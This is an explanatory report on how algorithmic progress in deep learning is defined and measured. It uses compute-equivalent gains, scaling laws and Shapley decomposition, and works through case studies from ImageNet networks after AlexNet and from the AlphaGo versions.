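# Where algorithmic progress in deep learning comes from and how it is distributed

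## What algorithmic progress is and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress in deep learning is any change that reduces the computation needed to train a neural network to a given level of performance. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them using examples. Algorithmic progress can come from a new network design, a better training procedure, or cleaner data.

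Developers have put about five times more computation into their largest models each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and better algorithms have also let them achieve more with each unit of computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares running better algorithms on a fixed set of machines to running the old ones on a larger set. The size of the gain from better algorithms is very uncertain. In an essay on AI software progress, the research group Epoch AI collected estimates for language models whose error bars together range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The range is wide partly because data are scarce and partly because researchers use the same term for different quantities.

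### Training, loss and compute

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text, calculates a small change to each parameter that would lower it, and applies those changes. Training repeats this step many times. The first stage, on general text, is called pre-training. Later training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, is called post-training.

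Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so researchers also test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or images with known answers. Benchmark scores are hard to compare because gains of the same size can differ in difficulty. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder than raising it from 89% to 94%. Researchers can address this by converting a score y into log-odds, ln(y/(1−y)), which stretches the scale near its ends, or by converting every improvement into the compute it saves.

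Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Compute therefore already includes the quantity of data, but not its content. Reaching the same performance with less compute counts as data progress if the developer switched to cleaner text, and as progress in the model recipe if the developer changed the architecture, optimizer, initialization or training schedule. The split of a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more tokens fits neither category well, but a better split is still algorithmic progress because it uses no extra compute.

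Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied that split. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and described the final losses with a formula, a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word of a text is never fully certain. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. Neither penalty reaches zero. Because the exponent a is near 0.35, doubling N removes only about a fifth of the second term, so a run that increases only model size and not data wastes much of its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens.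 It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same compute.

The five constants come from a curve fit, and the first fit was faulty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had used 20. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, and agrees with the ratio of 20, though the standard error on B is more than half of B. The form remains in wide use, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) confirms, but its constants describe one training recipe on one dataset.

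### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements whose inventors tested them on different benchmarks. The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the improvement and C′ is the compute the old method would need to reach the same performance.

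Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C.

Suppose a new filter for training text makes each token as useful as two of the old ones, so the last term of the scaling law becomes B/(2D)^b. Each run below uses the corrected constants and the best split between parameters and tokens for its budget.

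| Data | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 7.0 billion | 144 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.172 |
| Filtered | 7.0 billion | 72 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 2.172 |
| Filtered | 9.9 billion | 101 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.131 |
| Old | 9.9 billion | 201 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.131 |

The first two rows show the gain. Training on the filtered data reaches the same loss with half the compute, so f(6 × 10²¹) = 2. The same argument holds for any compute budget, so f(C) = 2 everywhere, which makes the filter a scale-invariant improvement. For a scale-dependent improvement, f changes with C. The last two rows show the effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the gain. A developer who uses 6 × 10²¹ FLOP on filtered data gets a result that previously required 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

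In this example, doubling effective compute lowered the loss by only 0.04, so a small improvement in loss can translate into a large gain in effective compute. For the same reason, an error of 0.01 in the measured loss would shift the estimated gain by about 17%.

Hernandez and Brown applied the same multiplication to a whole field. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell 25-fold. Together, these give a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They rightly called this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because the 25-fold figure comes from one task and many of the largest runs were for other tasks.

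The multiplication is reliable only when f is constant. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match those of 2024 with the compute that 2024 algorithms could save while matching those of 2020. If the gain is constant, the two are equal. Otherwise they can differ, and published figures often don't specify which one they measure.

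Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, causes a different problem. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute, a nominal efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. The usual accounting, however, leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI adds that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level that some larger model has already reached, but does not let a developer with the same budget go beyond it. A gain in effective compute ordinarily means that a developer can get better results from the same budget.

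The gain from a method also depends on the test, so no single figure describes it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the post-training behind InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, produced a gain of more than 3,900 times on instruction following, more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks and none on many more.

### Three ways to measure it

The most direct method is to fix a score and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, retrained a series of later networks, and found that by 2019 the best of them reached that accuracy with 44 times less compute. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the curve between compute and performance. However, it doesn't show why the required compute fell, because a new architecture, cleaner data and distillation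 all reduce it. The result can also depend on the chosen score. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites work on image recognition in which the estimated time for the required compute to halve varies by a factor of ten with the chosen threshold.

Most later studies of this kind collect figures for published systems instead of retraining them, so a few data points may determine the whole trend. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that pair implies algorithmic progress of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, per year.

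A statistical model uses all the systems at once and needs no threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a version of the scaling law to 231 language models, replacing N and D with effective parameters and effective data. Each is the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

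The model assumes that progress is a smooth trend that all developers share at any given date. This is false, and it can bias the result if developers with better methods also use more compute. New methods and larger budgets arrived together, so the data provide limited evidence of what either would have done alone. Ho and colleagues also state that their model cannot separate better data from better use of the same data, and that it cannot reliably estimate the contribution of any single innovation.

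Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, drop the assumption that all developers are equally good. They regress the log-odds of a benchmark score on training compute, release period and developer. Ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so they count any other effect of 0.79 as a tenfold gain in effective compute. This conversion still assumes that a period or developer multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every compute budget.

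Controlled retraining comes closest to identifying causes, because it changes one thing at a time. In an ablation, the experimenter removes or reverts one component and retrains the model. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trying several learning rates for each variant and comparing the compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside each layer) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

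Experiments like these take a lot of compute at full size. The largest Transformer in the study had about 29 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model, so conclusions about large models are extrapolations. The results also depend on tuning, because an old method with badly chosen settings makes its successor look better than it is. For example, researchers long thought that one of the older optimizers was inherently unsuited to Transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap. Progress in data is even harder to test this way, since a model's loss depends on the text and the tokenizer (the procedure that cuts text into tokens). Gundlach and colleagues ran no data ablations and relied on estimates from the literature, which they judged highly uncertain.

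### Dividing a gain among its causes

Even perfect experiments would not settle how to divide a total gain among its causes. Suppose that improvement A, added alone to an old method, has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, and that improvement B alone has a gain of 3. Together they would give 6 if they were independent, but suppose they partly fix the same weakness and give only 4. A's contribution then depends on the order in which they are added, because A gives a gain of 2 if it comes first but about 1.3 if it comes after B.

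| | Factor credited to A | Factor credited to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A added first | 2 | 2 |
| B added first | 1.33 | 3 |
| Shapley average | 1.63 | 2.45 |

Both orders account for the full factor of 4, and neither is more correct. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in economics. When inputs combine non-linearly, their contributions may not add up to the whole and often depend on the order in which the analyst removes them.

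The Shapley decomposition, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of adding the causes. Compute gains multiply, so it makes sense to average their logarithms. The total gain here is fourfold, or 2 doublings. A contributes 1 doubling if it comes first and 0.415 if it comes second, for an average of 0.71. B contributes 1.585 doublings if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.29. The averages add up to 2, and the shares are 35% for A and 65% for B.

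Gundlach and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. They reverted four components of a modern Transformer one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 3.55. When they reverted all four together, the gain was 1.33. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the joint gain is 2.7 when read off individual training curves instead of fitted ones. For the step from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the modern Transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7.

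Gundlach and colleagues call such gains sub-multiplicative, but the label can mislead because they measured by removal. Suppose the numbers from the earlier example described removals, so that removing A loses a factor of 2, removing B a factor of 3, and removing both a factor of 4. Then adding A alone to the old method gains a factor of only 4/3, and adding B alone a factor of only 2. Those multiply to 2.67, which is less than the 4 gained by adding both. Here the two parts depend on each other, whereas in the earlier example they overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind when they compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The Shapley shares are 35% and 65% in both cases, so they do not show which kind of interaction produced them.

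Shapley figures from different studies are also not automatically comparable, because the studies may divide up different quantities. Ho and colleagues divide up the fall in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from one model to another, while Mertens and colleagues divide up the variation in scores across a sample of models. An improvement shared by every model in that sample would explain none of the variation, however much compute it saved.

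### Running costs and new abilities

Training efficiency is also distinct from the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price per token at a fixed level of performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another of a 24.5-fold fall in the cost of a correct answer on one mathematics test and a 3.23-fold fall on a harder one. These prices depend on hardware, competition and how fully the machines are used, as well as on algorithms. Such factors also affect the dollar cost of training. Hernandez and Brown found a 10-fold fall over four years in the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, an image classifier, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of that accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year.

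Some methods trade one kind of efficiency for the other. Davidson and colleagues examined one in which a language model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. This improved performance on a mathematics benchmark by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Setting this up took about 0.05% of the compute used in the original training, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

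New abilities are the hardest case to measure, because a compute-equivalent gain can only be calculated if an older method could have reached the same performance. If the old method levels off below the new one, no amount of compute closes the gap, and f(C) is undefined. In other cases the comparison is possible in principle but too expensive to run. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, an early game-playing system, might have needed at least 1,000 times more compute to play Go at the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players. Their 44-fold figure also leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed, because the count starts with the first system to reach the score. They think this missing contribution is probably larger than the one they measured.

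Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds the distinction into an economic model of AI research. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. Older models of research combine the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli finds that implausible. The same objection applies to any figure that expresses a new ability as more of an old one.

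## Image recognition after AlexNet

Image recognition was the first area of deep learning in which researchers measured algorithmic progress, because it had a long-running common test. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images that people have labelled by content. From 2010 to 2017, a yearly contest used about 1.28 million of them, in 1,000 categories, as training data. A model's top-5 error is the share of test images for which the right label is not among its five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017. These results don't account for compute, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from using more of it.

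### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure by comparing AlexNet with 15 later networks. They trained open-source versions from scratch and counted the epochs, or passes through the training images, that each needed to match AlexNet. They then calculated training compute by multiplying epochs by images per epoch and operations per image. The target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own retrained AlexNet, below the 83.0% in the original AlexNet paper. For EfficientNet-b0, which needed the least compute, they used training figures from its developers.

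| Network | Epochs needed | Operations per image (billions) | Efficiency relative to AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 (2014) | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

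A 44-fold gain is about five and a half doublings, and Hernandez and Brown give the doubling time as 16 months. Hardware would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period if it had improved at the original rate of Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement.

GoogLeNet produced the largest single gain in efficiency, and small networks of the kind designed for phones produced the rest. ResNet, which won the contest in 2015, shows little gain by this measure. It popularized residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, though who invented them is disputed. ResNet-50 scores badly because it is far larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet's accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown scaled it down, its efficiency at that accuracy improved 2.1-fold. The table ranks networks by how little compute they need to reach 2012-level accuracy, a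 goal that few of their developers had.

Hernandez and Brown credit the gains to sparser connections, batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network during training), residual connections, automated architecture search and better choices of network size. This list rests more on informed opinion than on measurement, because they ran only a few ablations and relied on the accounts of the networks' inventors, who, as they point out, have an incentive to emphasize novelty. When they removed batch normalization from ShuffleNet, the network failed to learn at all, so they could not quantify its contribution.

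Some of the gain came from training rather than architecture. AlexNet was trained on its original schedule, which cuts the learning rate (the size of each training step) tenfold every 30 epochs. The later networks used a schedule that lowers the rate smoothly, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Under the old schedule, many of them had reached the target at epoch 31, just after the first cut.

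The estimate also depends on the starting point. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The estimate also leaves out the compute used to search for EfficientNet's architecture. Other choices probably made the estimate too low, because nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach a modest accuracy quickly, and the retrained AlexNet probably started from better initial values than the original.

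### A regression over 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining. They collected 124 ImageNet models and estimated the training compute of each, mostly from its architecture and number of epochs. They left out networks from automated architecture search, a rule that excludes EfficientNet. Their formula for top-1 accuracy P is

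P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute (C) and the number of images (D) are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. Accuracy is the product of a compute term and a data term, so a shortage of either compute or data limits it. When C and D are large, the error is roughly a compute penalty plus a data penalty, much as in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues.

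The two coefficients on year represent algorithmic progress. The estimates are 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute, so one year of progress raises C as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. This is equivalent to doubling compute every 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over resampled versions of the dataset and got a doubling time of 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25 months. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, so the two studies do not clearly disagree.

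Erdil and Besiroglu then used a Shapley decomposition to divide the predicted fall in error between pairs of well-known models.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change in data |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change in data |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
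| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Algorithms account for 25% to 70% of the improvement, depending on the pair. Epoch AI summarizes the result as 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data, which fits the step from AlexNet to the largest later networks but not the steps that start from ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101. Algorithms have a smaller share in the later steps because compute and data grew faster. The formula assumes a constant yearly rate of algorithmic progress, so the smaller share is not evidence that innovation slowed down. "Algorithms" here covers everything that improved with the publication date except compute and the number of images, so it includes training recipes and cleaner data as well as architectures.

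Most of the algorithmic share came through compute (C), so newer methods mainly reduced the need for compute. In the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, for example, 59.7 percentage points came through compute and 5.2 through data. Erdil and Besiroglu call these "compute-augmenting" and "data-augmenting" progress. (The latter is unrelated to data augmentation, which means randomly distorting training images.) The evidence for data-augmenting progress is weak, however. The estimate of β_year is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089. The sample was also too small to estimate the effect of data reliably without prior assumptions that keep the coefficients small.

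### Easy and hard thresholds

Hernandez and Brown's method requires choosing a target accuracy. To see how much this choice matters, Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted formula to predict how quickly the required compute would halve at different targets. The last column converts their halving times into yearly gains.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) | Implied gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
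| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

The pace rises because each generation of methods has an accuracy ceiling, σ(D), that it cannot exceed however large C becomes. For a training set the size of AlexNet's, this ceiling is 85.6% for the methods of 2012 and 87.8% for those of 2022, under the published coefficients. A target of 60% is far below both, so the older methods can reach it with a moderate amount of extra compute. At 84%, the 2012 methods are close to their ceiling and need enormous amounts of compute for each further gain, so the newer methods appear to save much more. At 88%, no amount of compute would have been enough in 2012, so the yearly gain is no longer meaningful.

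The tenfold difference in pace therefore comes almost entirely from the last row. The halving time changes by less than a third between the 60% and 84% targets. Hernandez and Brown found a similarly small effect when they repeated their measurement at ResNet-50's accuracy, with a doubling time of 17 months instead of 16. The variation in the table also depends on β_year, which may well be zero. If it were, the ceiling would not move, and the formula would give a halving time of about 8 months for every target below it. The general argument about ceilings is sound, but these data provide little evidence of how strong the effect is.

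Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Their table makes this doubtful. At 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's top-1 score, it gives an efficiency doubling time of 7.7 months, compared with the 16 months Hernandez and Brown measured. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that retrained networks benefit from modern software libraries. But faster libraries do not change the number of operations, so this could matter only for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from hardware time. The gap may be noise, since their interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16.

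Later work questioned whether there is a single rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that estimates which tie progress to the calendar may instead reflect growth in compute, because some methods help more at larger scale. Researchers also turned to language models, and Ho and colleagues applied a similar regression to them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still used the 44-fold gain as an example, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold a year.

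### Architecture or training method

None of these studies separates the effect of a network's architecture from that of its training recipe. Developers usually introduce new architectures with new recipes, and often compare them with the published scores of older networks trained with worse recipes. Two groups tested how much this matters by retraining ResNets, and one group left the architecture unchanged.

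Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, started with ResNet-200, a 200-layer network with 79.0% top-1 accuracy. Newer training methods alone raised its accuracy to 82.2%, and two small architecture changes raised it further to 83.4%. Training methods supplied about three quarters of the total gain. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept the ResNet-50 architecture and tuned only the training recipe. They also applied their recipe unchanged to other networks.

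| Network | Earlier accuracy | Retrained accuracy | Epochs, earlier and new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-200 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 90 and 350 |
| ResNet-50, long recipe | 76.1% | 80.4% | 90 and 600 |
| ResNet-50, short recipe | 76.1% | 78.1% | 90 and 100, on smaller images |
| EfficientNet-B0, long recipe | 77.1% | 77.0% | 350 and 600 |
| EfficientNet-B2, long recipe | 80.1% | 80.4% | 350 and 600 |

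The earlier figure for ResNet-50 comes from the standard version in PyTorch, a software library. The original recipe gave 75.3%. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* reports similar conclusions from a parallel effort on the same network.

Retraining closed ResNet-50's 4-point accuracy gap with EfficientNet-B2, so the gap had come from the training recipe. EfficientNet-B2 still needs only about a quarter as many operations per image, which gives its architecture an advantage in compute. That advantage can disappear on real hardware. Bello and colleagues built a larger ResNet that matched EfficientNet-B6's 84.0% accuracy. It used 1.8 times as many operations per image but ran 2.7 times faster on Google's AI chips, because EfficientNet's layers do little arithmetic for each value they fetch from memory. The 44-fold figure counts operations, so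 the time saved in practice may have been smaller.

A new training recipe can make the same architecture more accurate without reducing compute. The long recipe for ResNet-50 used almost seven times as many epochs as the original. The short recipe is a clearer case of algorithmic progress. It used smaller training images, which roughly halved the operations per image, so the full run took about 57% of the original compute and reached an accuracy 2 points higher. The compute-equivalent gain at the original accuracy was therefore more than 1.7.

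The long training recipes work mainly by getting more out of a fixed set of images. When Bello and colleagues trained ResNet-200 for 350 epochs instead of 90 without other changes, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.8% because it overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. Longer training helped only once they added methods that counteract overfitting, such as randomly distorting the images, randomly skipping layers, and softening the labels so that the network does not become too certain. These methods use more compute to ease the limit set by data. This fits poorly with Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that progress mostly saved compute, and is another reason to treat the small effect they found for data with caution.

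The split of credit between architecture and training also depends on the order in which changes are added, a problem that Shapley values address. Bello and colleagues added their changes one at a time, and the three-quarters share for training methods comes from that one order. One of the largest gains, 1.5 points, came from reducing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. In a separate test without the other methods against overfitting, the same reduction lowered ResNet-200's accuracy by 0.8 points.

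Using the same training recipe does not make the comparison fair, because the best recipe depends on the architecture. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, an image Transformer of about the same size. ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S with the first recipe (79.9% to 79.6% accuracy) but loses with the second (79.2% to 80.4%). The 0.3-point margin could be luck, because accuracy ranged from 79.5% to just under 80.0% across 100 runs of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds.

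The recipes may also suit ImageNet better than other tasks. After fine-tuning on five other image datasets, a ResNet-50 trained with the long recipe beat the standard one by at most 0.7 points. Bello and colleagues did gain 4 points when they adapted their methods to video classification, but they also observe that many of these methods are not used when training on very large image collections, where overfitting is less of a problem.

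### Later retests

Newer training recipes have continued to improve old networks. Hugging Face's *Trick or ResNet Treat* reports accuracies of 73–74% for ResNet-18 and 77–78% for ResNet-34, up from about 70% and 73% with the standard recipe. Hugging Face's *MobileNet Baselines* reports that MobileNet v1, one of the steps in the 44-fold trend, rose from about 71% to 74% when the developers of a successor retrained it. These are gains in final accuracy, usually from very long training, so they do not directly change how much compute MobileNet needed to match AlexNet.

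All these gains may be inflated if researchers tuned their recipes on the same ImageNet images they used to report results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of this practice with 36,000 trained models on five smaller image and language tasks, but not on ImageNet. They found that it usually inflated scores only slightly, and that the ranking of models hardly changed when all of them were tuned this way. Bello and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning on images they had set aside from the training set, and two of their networks scored within 0.1 points of their reported accuracy on ImageNet's separate test set. Tuning on the test images is therefore unlikely to explain gains of 3 or 4 points.

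*Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (Shahriar, 2026) compared nine small networks from 2016 to 2024 under one fine-tuning recipe on three datasets. A 2024 network came first on one dataset and a 2021 network on the other two. MobileNetV4-Conv-S, from 2024, did worse than MobileNetV3-Small, from 2019, on all three, despite using three times as many operations. The result held when both started from random parameters, which rules out differences in pre-training as the only cause. But Shahriar trained for 20 epochs with mostly one run per setting, and Wightman and colleagues showed how easily a shared recipe can favour one network over another.

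*ViT-5* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, updating the components of the Vision Transformer, a Transformer for images, while using a slightly modified version of an existing training recipe. The large model reached 86.0% on ImageNet, compared with 85.4% for the best earlier Vision Transformer and 85.5% for the best convolutional network, the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet. In log-odds, the improvement over the earlier Vision Transformer is about a fifth of ResNet-50's improvement from the long recipe.

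## From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero: gains from a simpler architecture

In Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. The effect of architecture can be seen more directly in Go than in image recognition, because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built four main versions of its program AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017 and tested some of their parts separately. The last version, AlphaGo Zero, had fewer parts than the others and was the strongest. People often cite it as an example of progress through simplification, but it also had a deeper network, a new training method and a very large compute budget.

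### What each version contained

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes all four versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in October 2015, had two convolutional networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, and the value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through self-play (games against itself). The networks' inputs included hand-designed features, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones.

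AlphaGo Fan chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It used both the value network and rollouts to evaluate the positions it reached. In a rollout, a fast, crude policy plays the game to the end. AlphaGo Lee, a larger program of similar design, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

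| Version | Training data | Inputs | Networks | Rollouts | Hardware for playing | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan | Human games, then self-play | Hand-made features | Separate, convolutional | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| Lee | Human games, then self-play | Hand-made features | Separate, convolutional | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| Master | Human games, then self-play | Hand-made features | Joint, residual | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
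| Zero | Self-play only | Stones on the board | Joint, residual | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

TPUs are Google's own AI chips. Elo is a rating of playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time.

AlphaGo Zero did not use human games, hand-made features, rollouts or separate policy and value networks, although Master had already merged the two networks. DeepMind still built in some knowledge of Go by giving the program the rules and scoring system, matching the network to the board's grid, and using the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

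### How self-play trains the network

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the current position, the seven positions before it and whose turn it is. It outputs a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. Training starts from random parameters and repeats a cycle:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation moves down the tree of continuations by choosing the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions found so far beyond that move. U is proportional to p × √(total visits)/(1 + visits to that move), so it favours moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. At a new position, the network supplies p and v, and the program adds v to the averages along the path.
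2. **Play.** The share of visits that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π and continues until the game ends.
3. **Update.** The result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. This moves v towards the actual result and p towards the search's choices.
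4. **Check.** The new network takes over self-play if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current one.

The cycle works because the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. Training the network to imitate the search improves its first guesses, and better guesses make the next search stronger. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about 2,100 points below the full program.

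### Where the improvement came from

Silver and colleagues tested the two architectural changes separately. They trained four versions, one for each combination of separate or joined networks and convolutional or residual layers, on the same 2 million games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. All four used the same search and had 5 seconds per move. Residual layers added over 600 Elo, and joining the two networks added around another 600.

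The joint network simplified the architecture. It was slightly worse at predicting the moves of human professionals but better at predicting who would win. It also needed less computation, so the search could examine more positions in 5 seconds. Silver and colleagues consider it more important that training on both tasks forces the network to learn a representation of the board that is useful for both.

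The residual layers were a new component, taken from image recognition. The residual network was also deeper, with 39 layers in its main body compared with 12 in the convolutional network, so it needed roughly three times as much computation per position. The 600-point gain therefore reflects both the shortcut connections and the larger network. The residual network still won at equal thinking time, even though its search could examine fewer positions.

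The experiment probably understates the value of the better architecture in one respect, because all four networks learned from games that a strong program had already played. In self-play, a weaker network would also have produced weaker games to learn from. The results are in Elo, and converting them into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much extra training each design would need to catch up.

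Comparing AlphaGo Zero with Master gives a rough test of how much Zero gained by giving up human knowledge. Zero was 1,446 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Master, which still used human games, hand-made features and rollouts, was already 1,119 points stronger than Lee. Zero used none of the three and was 327 points stronger than Master. Silver and colleagues do not report Master's network size or training time, so differences in either may explain part of that 327-point gap.

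The training loop was the other new component, and no experiment isolated its contribution. The closest test used a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture that learned only from human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. But the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Human games were therefore a poor substitute for self-play, though they might still have been a useful starting point.

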